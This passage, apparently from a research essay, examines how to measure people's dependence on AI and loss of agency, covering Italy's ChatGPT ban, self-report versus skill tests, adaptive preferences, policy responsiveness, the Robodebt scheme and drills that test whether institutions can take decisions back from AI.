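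Waiting was also a common response in the South Korean study. Oh and colleagues found that participants postponed tasks, abandoned some, and accepted lower standards in their writing. They often underestimated how long work would take, and a private English teacher sometimes worked overtime. But some found people more helpful than the chatbot, and participants said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own. All of them knew they would have their tools back after four days, so the study is weak evidence about a permanent loss. One student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment due.

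Companies also withdraw models permanently. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after complaints. Downtime figures don't include such changes because the service keeps running. Even if a newer model is better for most people, the bookkeeper may need weeks to rewrite her instructions and find out which kinds of entry the new model gets wrong.

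### Italy's month without ChatGPT

In the best-studied withdrawal, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for four weeks. Two research teams used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, by comparing Italians with programmers in other European countries.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed programmers' activity for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Italian programmers' productivity, measured by the projects they started and the code they contributed, fell by 6.4% during the ban, then recovered to its earlier level. Less experienced programmers were the most affected. Programmers also took up new programming languages 8.4% less often during the ban, though the evidence for this is weaker.

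Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, looked only at the first four working days of the ban and found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code may have been slowing beginners down. An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that output fell by about 50% for two days. The 2024 paper replaces it and uses a larger sample.

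Both studies can be right, since beginners might gain in the first few days and lose over a month. But they also disagree about what programmers could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues say that no comparable chatbot was publicly available in the three countries they studied. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Italian searches for software that could evade the ban. The studies therefore measured the effect of losing one tool when some substitutes remained.

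The 6.4% fall is also an average over all programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of them had been using it, the fall would be about 19% for each user. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so its users had had little time to lose skills, and a ban after ten years of use could do much more damage.

Pettit might not call the ban domination, because he accepts state power when citizens can force officials to respect their interests, for example through elections, campaigns, or rules that bind officials. The Italian authority acted under privacy law, and it lifted the ban after OpenAI addressed its concerns. If a company blocked the same users for the same four weeks on a whim, the loss of output would be identical, but the company would be exercising the kind of power Pettit objects to.

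### Measuring how easily people could leave

An analyst can measure how exposed the bookkeeper is without predicting what the company will do, for example by measuring her time to recover. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* lists 22 ChatGPT incidents in the year to 3 September 2026, averaging about an hour each, but this measures how quickly the service recovers. To find out how quickly the bookkeeper would recover if the service never came back, her firm could switch off the tool without warning and let her use anything else she can find. If she finishes 15 accounts in the first week, 25 in the second, 40 in the third and her usual 50 in the fourth, her time to recover is three weeks, and she has finished 70 fewer accounts than usual.

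The cost of switching includes those 70 accounts, the hours she spends moving client records and testing the new tool, and any difference in price. Expressing the total in weeks of income would make it comparable between occupations. A rising total would mean users were becoming easier to exploit, even if no service ever failed.

The third indicator is the number of independent suppliers, which is hard to count because two bookkeeping tools with different names may use the same model or the same data centre. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at once, according to Schoon's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (2026). The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) adds Gemini. Whatever the cause, someone who subscribed to several of these services as a precaution could have found none of them working.

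Market shares matter too if many people have to switch together. One bookkeeper could easily move to a smaller supplier, but the smaller suppliers might not have enough computing power for everyone. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT receives 77% of all traffic to generative AI services. Economists convert shares into an effective number of suppliers by squaring each share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total, so four equal suppliers count as four. With one supplier at 77%, the result is between 1.5 and 1.7, however the others divide the rest.

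These indicators come closer to measuring Pettit's concern than p does, because a company has less power over customers who can leave easily. He accepts that independence from other people's favour comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for them to impose their will. But a person with many possible suppliers may find that they all refuse her for the same reason. An index should therefore also record how much notice a supplier must give before withdrawing service and whether she can appeal to someone outside the company.

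### Guaranteed access

An experiment could test whether the power to withdraw a tool affects people even when nobody exercises that power. Researchers could provide the same tool at the same price to two randomly chosen groups of bookkeepers. One group would get a binding five-year guarantee of access, with an independent appeal if the company supplying the tool tried to end it. The other would have ordinary terms that let the company close an account at any time. The company would not withdraw the tool from anyone.

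If the bookkeepers without a guarantee complained less about faults, accepted worse terms or turned down long contracts with clients, the company's power would have narrowed what they could do. Capability theorists would then have to count that loss, even with p at zero. If the two groups behaved alike and withdrawals stayed rare, someone who cares only about opportunities could reasonably include all 50 accounts in the capability set.

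Pettit could accept either result and still say that the bookkeepers without a guarantee were less free. Data cannot settle whether living under a power that nobody uses wrongs a person, because that is a moral question. A statistical office would not have to take a side, since it could publish what people can do with AI alongside how long they would need to recover if their supplier cut them off.

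## Can people tell whether they have lost power?

Testing people without their tools is expensive, so most measures of agency rely on asking people how much control they feel they have. Their answers can reveal a loss of power only if people notice the loss and do not get used to it.

### Two questions about control

UNDP's *Expanding agency for collective action* (2024), a chapter of the 2023/24 Human Development Report, uses two questions from the international World Values Survey. In the first, people rate their control over their own lives from 1 to 10. About half choose 8 or more, which UNDP counts as high control. In the second, people say how much their country's political system allows "people like you to have a say in what the government does". Only 31% answer "a great deal" or "a lot".

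These figures depend on the cut-offs. UNDP describes the other 68% as having little influence, but that group includes people who answered "some". The figures also weight each country equally, whatever its population. The interviews took place between 2017 and 2022, before most people used AI chatbots, so they offer a baseline.

The answers partly reflect people's circumstances. The poorest tenth are three times as likely to report very low control over their lives as people in the richer half. But the questions are too broad to show what AI has changed. If the bookkeeper's rating fell from 8 to 6, the cause might be her AI tool, her health or her marriage.

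Some surveys ask narrower questions, such as who decides on major household purchases. AI researchers often ask people to rate their own skill or their performance on a task they have just finished. These answers are easier to check.

### What only the person knows

If two managers let an AI system handle purchasing, their company's records will look the same for both, even if one is relieved and the other feels pushed aside. An outsider can count the decisions the managers gave up, but has to ask them which ones they wanted to keep. Open-ended questions can also reveal losses that researchers did not think to test for.

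Research on health supports this argument. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review by Idler and Benyamini, who found that people's ratings of their own health usually improved predictions of mortality. This may be because people notice symptoms before a doctor makes a diagnosis. Feelings of lost control would be similarly useful evidence if they predicted losses that researchers could later confirm.

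### Fifty-one people who use AI every day

The most detailed study of how AI affects people's sense of agency is Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. Between April and July 2025, they studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore through video diaries and two-hour interviews in homes and offices. Most participants felt more able to shape their lives, and they described gains of five kinds:

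- **Instrumental:** completing tasks, such as fixing a door
- **Cognitive:** thinking clearly and forming opinions
- **Affective:** understanding and managing emotions
- **Relational:** dealing with other people
- **Structural:** finding a way through institutions and complex systems, and shaping them

Participants reported the fewest structural gains. One parent in Singapore learned enough about autism to judge whether clinicians were competent, but this helped the parent deal with a system, not change it. Participants generally did not feel that AI helped them influence the labour market, the government or AI itself. As people use more AI, answers to UNDP's two questions could therefore show more people feeling in control of their own lives but no more feeling that they have a say in government.

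Many participants also feared losing abilities. One man, pleased with how AI helped him analyse data, caught himself wanting to ask it to do a simple sum and worried about "getting dumb". But neither these fears nor AI's failures made people plan to use it less. A chatbot said it would make a presentation for one business owner to show investors, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to produce one. She kept using AI because she felt, though nobody can check this, that it had raised her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

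Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or that people may have become more confident without gaining skills or material benefits. AI might also improve what people can do now while undermining what they can do later. Four of the nine authors, including the lead author, worked at Google, which funded the study and sells a chatbot. Google has an interest in findings that chatbots empower people, though these warnings go against that interest.

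The choice of participants is a bigger limitation. The study included only daily users, so it may have missed people who stopped using chatbots because they felt less capable. Participants with unstable lives reported the largest gains in felt agency, while a young man who had long felt in control of his life reported none. These gains may therefore depend as much on how little control people had before as on what AI lets them do.

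### Othello with and without help

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people thought they had done with how well they actually did. Participants played the end of a game of Othello, in which two players compete to cover the board with their own discs. A group of 111 had an AI assistant with access to the best next move, and another 100 played without one. Everyone then played two similar endgames without AI.

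People who used the assistant finished the first game with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those who played alone. In the later games, the AI group's lead shrank to a quarter of a disc, which could easily be due to chance. But the AI group still rated its success in those games higher, at 2.95 out of 7 compared with 2.51. Both ratings are below the middle of the scale, so neither group thought it had played well.

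Such a difference would distort a survey that tracks a population over time. Suppose the share of people who use AI rises from 20% to 80%, and users still rate themselves 0.44 points higher for the same performance. The average rating would rise from about 2.6 to 2.9 even though nobody had improved. Within each group, however, people who rated themselves higher tended to have more discs, with a correlation of just over 0.4. Self-ratings were therefore of some use for comparing people who had all had AI, but less useful for comparing them with people who had not.

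Success with the assistant was a worse guide to unaided performance. Among the 97 people in the AI group who finished every game, assisted and unaided performance correlated at −0.307, so those who did better with help tended to do somewhat worse without it. People who often asked for the next move did better in the first game and worse in the others. The study did not assign people to ask for moves, so the habit may not have caused the difference.

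One participant mostly typed "now?" and narrowly won the assisted game, then rated themselves 6 out of 7. After losing both unaided games, the same person rated themselves 1. Li and colleagues picked out this extreme case, but it suggests that people can recognise a lack of ability once they have to work alone. The study covered only one session, so it cannot show whether people notice a skill fading over years.

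### What people misjudge

People sometimes judge their unaided ability accurately. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, and asked a separate group to predict how long the tasks would take. On average, the predictions for working alone were about right, but the group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds when it saved only 7.5. Using AI did not correct this mistake, as people who had just used it were more inclined to believe that it was faster and chose it more often for the next tasks.

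People seem to find it harder to judge what they have learned with help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people who practise a task with support and are later tested without it tend to overestimate how well they understand the task. It also cites the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which students who had practised with unrestricted AI did not realise that they had done worse in the later exam.

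People also misjudge what they achieve with AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems better with AI but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Weak performers usually overestimate themselves more than strong performers do, but with AI this difference shrank or disappeared.

People's general ratings of their own skill appear to be the least informative. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test results and found a correlation of only 0.055. One of the tests had a correlation of 0.58 with another objective test, so the low figure is not simply due to unreliable tests. All three studies came from one research programme, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. Even so, surveys that ask people whether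 they are good at using AI may reveal little about their actual skill.

### When wants shrink to fit

A person can answer every question accurately and still give a misleading picture of her power, because what she wants may have changed. Sen worried that people who can do little about their deprivation learn to want little, a problem known as adaptive preferences. Nussbaum adds that a woman raised to believe that education is not for women may not want any. This is one reason Nussbaum proposes a list of capabilities that does not depend on what people currently want.

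Suppose a resident wants ten things from her council and gets four, a success rate of 40%. After years of automated refusals, she stops wanting the other six. Her success rate is now 100%, although the council does no more for her than before. Any measure of whether people get what they want, including effective power and the share of users who achieve their goals, can rise because people want less.

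AI could make the problem worse by influencing what she wants. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it has helped to create or narrow. If the resident's AI assistant suggests only requests that the council usually grants, she may be satisfied without thinking of the others. People can also be satisfied while their judgement is distorted, as when Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential.

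But a change in what someone wants is not always a loss. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that any system people interact with influences what they come to want, and that some of this influence is legitimate. Schools, for example, deliberately encourage fairness and tolerance. The resident may also have learned that some of her requests would have harmed her neighbours.

Researchers could give a random half of such residents an official with the power to grant the other six requests. If these residents soon made the requests again, they had probably given up on them rather than lost interest. If they did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because their wants might have changed for good reasons or adapted so deeply that a new opportunity could not revive them.

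### Overruling people who are content

An analyst who discounts what contented people say can dismiss any answer she dislikes, and she may also be wrong about them. A translator who happily leaves her work to AI may have better uses for her time, and she has no duty to want what the analyst would want in her place. Critics call it paternalistic to discount what such people say, and doing so seems to conflict with the aim of defending people's power over their own lives.

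Capability theorists can reply that recording a missing opportunity does not force anyone to take it. Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities rather than functionings partly so that someone with enough food remains free to fast. Similarly, a researcher who finds that the translator can no longer work without AI is not telling her that she should stop using it.

This reply works well for questions of fact. The translator is the best authority on whether she wants to work without AI, but a test is better evidence of whether she could. The reply works less well if the analyst claims that AI caused the translator's contentment. That claim needs evidence about how her wants changed. The analyst should examine discontent just as critically, since alarming news about AI could make people feel less powerful than they are. A statistical office could avoid overruling anyone by publishing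 people's answers next to their test results.

### A shared yardstick

Even people whose wants have not changed may mean different things by the same words. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes Sen's example of two Indian states. Kerala had the country's highest literacy and longest life expectancy but also its highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, with much poorer medical care and shorter lives, had one of the lowest.

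King and colleagues correct for such differences with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people that respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in these ratings show how people use the scale.

In an invented example, the bookkeeper rates how much say three people have in their workplace's use of AI, from 1 (none) to 5 (unlimited). Ana's team chooses its own tools. Beth can make suggestions, and her manager sometimes follows them. Carla finds out about new tools when they appear on her screen.

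| Person rated | 2026 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 |
| Beth | 2 | 4 |
| Carla | 1 | 2 |
| The bookkeeper herself | 3 | 3 |

Her rating of herself has not changed, so an ordinary survey would find no loss. But she placed herself between Beth and Ana in 2026 and between Carla and Beth in 2036. She now calls a lower level of influence "some say". With three vignettes, the method converts her answers to a scale from 1 (below Carla) to 7 (above Ana), on which she has fallen from 5 to 3.

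A correction of this kind can reverse a result. In a 2002 survey of 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office. After the correction, the Mexican respondents ranked higher. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of an invented man without clean water who cannot vote and "suffers in silence".

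The method assumes that respondents apply the same standards to themselves as to the invented people, and that they all understand the descriptions in the same way. The second assumption could fail over ten years if, for example, people in 2036 took it for granted that Beth's manager was an AI system. King and colleagues also asked people to pick the vignette closest to their own situation, but this worked less well, partly because people struggled to keep all the vignettes in mind.

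Vignettes correct for differences in how people use a scale, but not for the loss of the wants they are asked about. Respondents to the 2002 survey reported how much say they had over issues that interested them, so someone who had stopped caring about clean water could truthfully report a lot of say over the few issues she still cared about.

### Pairing each answer with a test

Health researchers can compare what people report with medical tests on the same people. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) did this for high blood pressure and lung disease, and found that people's reports substantially understated how common both were. High blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so people may have it without knowing. A bookkeeper who never works without her AI tool may also not know that she has become slower without it.

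A statistical office could ask bookkeepers how many accounts they could finish in a week without AI, then test them, and repeat both two years later. Suppose the tests show that regular AI users fell from 25 accounts to 15. Their own estimates might follow any of these patterns.

| Pattern | Estimate in 2026 | Estimate in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 25 | 15 |
| Constant overestimate | 30 | 20 |
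| Unnoticed loss | 25 | 25 |

If people estimate their ability accurately, that would support using self-report, especially if those whose scores fell most also reported the largest falls. If they overestimate it by a constant amount, self-report would still show the trend correctly. If they don't notice their loss, self-report would be unreliable for this purpose. The evidence against it would be strongest if bookkeepers who did not use AI estimated their own ability accurately, because the survey would then become less reliable as more people adopted AI, which is when it would be most needed.

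People could also report a loss of control while their test scores stayed the same. If they were later more likely to lose their jobs or their say at work, they would have noticed something the tests missed, much as self-rated health helps to predict mortality. If they were not, their answers might reflect their mood or the news.

Regular testing might change the results, because people would learn how well they work alone. Maier and colleagues ran an experiment in which people practised fractions with an AI assistant and then took a test alone. Telling people how much help they had requested, and what this meant for their skills, roughly halved the odds that they asked for complete answers and improved their later test scores. The office would therefore need a second group of bookkeepers, questioned at the same times but tested only at the end.

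## Can measures of individuals detect the capture of institutions?

Institutional capture, in which an institution keeps running but no longer answers to the people it should serve, can happen while each of those people becomes more capable. A statistical office could accurately test what every resident of a town can do with and without AI, and still not find out whether the town's officials listen to them.

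### Eight thousand objections

Suppose a town has 10,000 residents. Writing a good objection to a building plan takes a weekend and some knowledge of planning law, so the planning office receives only 400 a year. Then AI assistants reduce the work to five minutes. The office now receives more objections than its officers can read, so they stop reading them and send an automatic reply.

| | Before AI | With AI |
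|---|---|---|
| Residents able to write a competent objection | 1,500 | 9,000 |
| Objections per year | 400 | 8,000 |
| Objections that officers read | 400 | 0 |
| Objections that change a plan | 40 | 0 |

A survey of residents' abilities would find that six times as many people can object, even though residents have collectively lost all their influence. No resident can fix this by giving up her assistant, because the officers wouldn't read a handwritten objection either.

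A capability theorist can answer that the survey asked about the wrong ability. Residents want to influence what gets built, and they no longer have a real opportunity to do so. But this loss is hard to detect by studying residents one at a time. Even before AI, at most 40 of them changed a plan in any year, so a random sample of 1,000 would have included about four. A fall from four to none could be due to chance. An investigator who opened the office's files would find that 40 of 400 objections succeeded before AI and that none of 8,000 succeeded afterwards.

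### What a group can do

The residents could recover some influence by forming an association and submitting one joint objection to each plan, because the officers would have time to read it. In LibreTexts, Robeyns reserves the term "collective capability" for cases like this, where a group has to act together to secure a capability for its members. One of her examples is the vote, which people won through the women's movement and the anti-apartheid movement.

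Researchers disagree about whether collective capabilities are a separate category. Michael Murphy treats an indigenous group's political self-determination as a collective capability that should be a central aim of development. Robeyns accepts the term but considers collective capabilities a subset of personal ones, because individuals enjoy what the group secures. She also warns against calling every social process a capability. On her account, the officers' habit of reading objections would be part of the social structure that shapes what residents can do.

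This dispute matters less for measurement than it might seem to. Even if only individuals have capabilities, testing people separately may not measure those capabilities. For example, a resident's score for writing objections is the same whether or not anyone reads them.

### How good advice could drain shared knowledge

A community can also lose knowledge that no single member is responsible for maintaining. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI could cause this. The model shows what follows from its assumptions and is not evidence that such a loss is happening.

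In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for instance, needs to know how bonds work and how much risk she can bear. People learn both at once, and what they learn about the world adds to a stock that everyone can use. AI advises each person about her own situation, so she has less reason to study and adds less to the stock. Meanwhile the world changes and old knowledge becomes less useful. In simplified form, the stock develops like this:

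1 ÷ next stock = 1 ÷ (present stock + new learning) + rate of change

Suppose the rate of change is 0.1 and the stock is 5. The community needs 5 units of new learning each period to keep the stock at 5, because 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI permanently halves the learning, the stock falls to 4.3 after one period and eventually settles at 3.9.

A single drop in learning therefore does not destroy the stock of general knowledge. The stock collapses only if learning keeps falling as the stock shrinks, which can happen because people with little general knowledge gain less from studying their own situation. In the model, this decline can reinforce itself only if effort is very sensitive to its reward, with an elasticity above 4, so that a 10% smaller reward reduces effort by more than a third. The stock then has a tipping point, below which it declines to zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping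 point, and beyond a critical accuracy the stock collapses from any starting level.

If effort is less sensitive, more accurate AI still lowers the stock of general knowledge but leaves people better informed about their own situations. A test of how well each person understands their own situation would therefore show improvement while the community's knowledge declined.

In the model, people's long-run welfare rises with AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the work describes a possible policy of suspending such AI until knowledge recovers and then permanently capping its accuracy. The cap would be difficult to set. Where a tipping point exists, the formula for very large communities puts the best accuracy at more than 80% of the accuracy that causes collapse, so a modest error in estimating either could put the cap high enough to cause collapse.

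The result depends heavily on assuming that advice about one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge, and that AI contributes no general knowledge itself. The second assumption is doubtful, since Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extension of their model where AI does contribute, some knowledge survives a collapse. They also cite evidence that people have become less active on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This supports the claim that people contribute less to shared knowledge when AI can answer their questions, but it does not show that a tipping point exists.

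### An assumption of 8% a year

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models a similar spiral inside governments. Officials concentrate on visible crises and delegate other decisions to AI. They then lose the expertise to challenge its recommendations, and so delegate more. The main equation is:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if capacity goes unused)

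An institution that delegated half its decisions and left its capacity unused would lose 13% of that capacity a year, or about half of it in five years. Sahoo estimates that governments would pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. The estimate rises to 40 to 50 years if rates of loss are much lower, and falls to 8 to 12 years if they are higher.

Sahoo considers the conclusion robust because governments reach that point in every scenario. But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise. If delegation continues, capacity would eventually fall below any threshold at any fixed rate of loss.

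The cited sources do not establish the 8% figure either. Sahoo credits only one of them with a loss of about 8% a year, a 1989 book cited for the privatisation of Britain's prison service, but Britain's first privately run prison did not open until 1992. An article cited for losses when people change roles is titled *Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity*. Sahoo also mixes losses per month, per year and per task. Sahoo treats a loss of 10% to 15% a month as support for a similar annual rate, but it would compound to 72% to 86% a year.

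A test against American budget data has a similar problem. Sahoo puts 2007 spending on prevention at $150 billion, or about 86% of federal spending, but the federal government spent more than $2 trillion that year. The 8% is best treated as an assumption. Some of Sahoo's proposed indicators could still be useful, such as how long experts stay in preventive roles and how often people challenge AI recommendations. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking how much time people have to make decisions.

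### Does policy follow opinion?

Political scientists can measure whether governments answer to people by estimating policy responsiveness, the extent to which public support for a proposal makes its adoption more likely. This is more direct than asking people in surveys whether they have a say in government, which records only their impressions, because it compares what people wanted with what the government did.

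In the best-known study, published in 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. They estimated support among people with middle incomes and among affluent people at the 90th income percentile, recorded the positions of interest groups, and checked whether each change happened within four years. Bashir (2015) reprints their coefficients. A higher coefficient means a stronger association with adoption.

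| Whose preferences | Analysed alone | Analysed together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on US government policy. Newspapers called the country an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page did not.

Bashir objects that middle-income and affluent Americans want such similar things that the method cannot reliably separate their influence. The correlation between their preferences is 0.94, or 0.78 after a correction for survey error. Bashir simulated data in which middle-income Americans had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20% of the simulations, the method estimated middle-income Americans' influence as essentially zero.

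In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien counted how often the affluent and the middle got their way when they disagreed. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies. On the other 185, the affluent won 98 times and the middle 87, a difference that could be due to chance. But the affluent had more success in getting new policies adopted. Policies that only they favoured passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for those that only the middle favoured.

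Gilens had also tried restricting the analysis to policies on which income groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this restriction produced Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds within parts of the data disappears when researchers combine them. An invented example with equal numbers of policies in each row shows how this can happen.

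| More supportive group | Support among poorer people | Support among affluent people | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Affluent | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Poorer | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Poorer | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Within each half of the table, policies with more support among poorer people pass more often. In the combined data, the government adopts 30% of policies whether 30%, 50% or 70% of poorer people support them, so their opinions seem not to matter. Adoption rises from 20% to 40% as affluent support increases. These combined figures could come from a government that followed only the affluent, or from one that responded to poorer people while something else, such as business lobbying, helped the policies in the upper half.

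Enns therefore thinks the data cannot show which income group has influence. They do show that policy follows the public as a whole about as closely as it follows business interests. The data also cannot show how much power billionaires have, because the 90th percentile was a family income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together.

An older part of the dispute concerns what influence means. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that policy can end up close to what middle-income people want even if politicians follow only the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that people who get what they want only because someone else wants it too lack effective power.

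### Finding an effect of AI

Repeating the study would be a slow way to detect a change caused by AI. Suppose the government used to adopt 45% of popular proposals and 25% of unpopular ones, and AI halves that 20-percentage-point gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need roughly 1,400 proposals from before it and 1,400 from after. Gilens's data contain about 81 proposals a year, so collecting the second set would take 17 years, plus up to four more to see whether the government adopted them.

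Even then, the change might have another cause, such as a new party in power or different campaign finance rules. AI could also make responsiveness look better by persuading people to want what the government already plans. And the method covers only proposals that pollsters ask about, so it would miss options that an AI system removed before the polling.

Smaller decisions offer more cases and quicker results. Enns recommends audit studies and field experiments, in which researchers test how officials respond. For example, 100 planning offices could introduce the same AI system in a random order over three years. Independent planners who didn't know which offices had the system would judge which objections raised a valid point, and researchers would calculate the share of those points that the decisions addressed. If the share fell after offices introduced the system but not in offices still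 waiting for it, AI would be the likely cause. The result would apply to planning but not necessarily to a national parliament.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, shows what different measures might have detected in a real institution. It used a simple automated calculation, not modern AI. People on welfare had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the Department of Human Services divided their yearly income from tax records by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match what they had reported.

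This calculation was wrong for anyone whose income varied. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income, would average $1,000 a fortnight over the year. The department would conclude that she had hidden $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Before Robodebt, officers manually reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted the people concerned.

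Mortgage Business reports that the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). The table reconstructs what three kinds of data could have shown.

| Data | Likely signs | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| National income figures | Almost none | Possibly never |
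| Decision records | Debts raised without an officer's check, then tribunal rulings against averaging | 2015, when the scheme began |
| Capability survey of people on welfare | People unable to get an official to reconsider a debt | The first survey after debt notices arrived |

The government recovered about $2,000 per person on average, which is a lot for someone on benefits but barely visible in national figures. Repaying a debt also reduces savings, not income. Some people took out loans or drew on their pensions to pay. A capability survey could have detected their difficulties, but only if it included enough welfare recipients, because less than 2% of the population was affected.

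Decision records would have given the earliest warning, but the government had plenty of warnings. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. The summary of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept averaging incomes for almost three more years. A useful measure of institutional capture would therefore include how long an institution takes to correct an error after a well-founded warning.

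Counting who decides could have been misleading here. A calculation produced the individual debts, but officials and ministers chose to keep the scheme, so every decisive coalition on that question was human. Australians also still had ways to correct it. A court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020, and a new government set up the royal commission in 2022.

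### Practising without the machine

Some institutions might find that they can't take decisions back from AI when they want to. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the ability to do so, which they call reversibility capacity. They argue that an organisation has to keep human expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and the means for people to deliberate. RAND researchers are also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

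A planning office that uses AI to decide 100 applications a week could test its reversibility capacity with an annual drill:

1. An auditor arrives without notice and selects one week's applications at random.
2. Staff decide them without AI, using only the records and procedures they would have if the system were gone. The AI system's decisions still take effect, so the drill does not delay any applicant.
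3. Independent planners grade both sets of decisions without knowing which came from people.
4. The office's head shows the auditor who has the authority to switch the system off, and what the supplier's contract allows.

Suppose eight officers finish 40 applications and the graders find their decisions sound. The office could immediately take back its 40 most important decisions each week. To take back all 100, it would need 12 more officers, and if training one takes two years, this could take at least that long. The office should repeat the drill every year, because a growing shortage of officers would be a warning even if the AI system was working well.

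A drill in one office can overstate how well a whole country would cope. The office might plan to hire 12 experienced planners from neighbouring towns, but if every town did the same, there would not be enough planners. A national regulator should therefore add up the shortages across offices and compare the total with the number of qualified people available.

The drill also doesn't measure whether an institution that can change course would do so. Australia's welfare department reviewed files manually until 2015, so it would probably have passed a drill in 2016. The regulator should also record who outside the institution can force a change, and how long officials take to comply when a tribunal rules against them.

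### When asking individuals would be enough

The case for relying on individual measures is strongest when capture harms identifiable people, as Robodebt did. It is weaker in the town, where each resident loses a small chance of influencing a plan. A survey could still detect that loss by asking residents whether they or anyone they know had changed a plan in the past year. If each resident knows 100 others and people talk about their successes, about a third would have said yes before AI, and nobody would after the officers stopped reading objections.

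Researchers could test such surveys in the 100 planning offices. Each year, they would survey residents about their abilities and influence, and separately count the valid objections that officers addressed. If residents' answers worsened within a year in nearly every town where officers became less responsive, and seldom worsened elsewhere, the surveys would be enough to detect the capture of planning offices. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison for courts, welfare offices and parliaments.

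If residents' answers stayed the same or improved while officers ignored valid objections more often, a statistical office would have to keep auditing the institutions directly. It would need particularly detailed records where an AI system filters the options.
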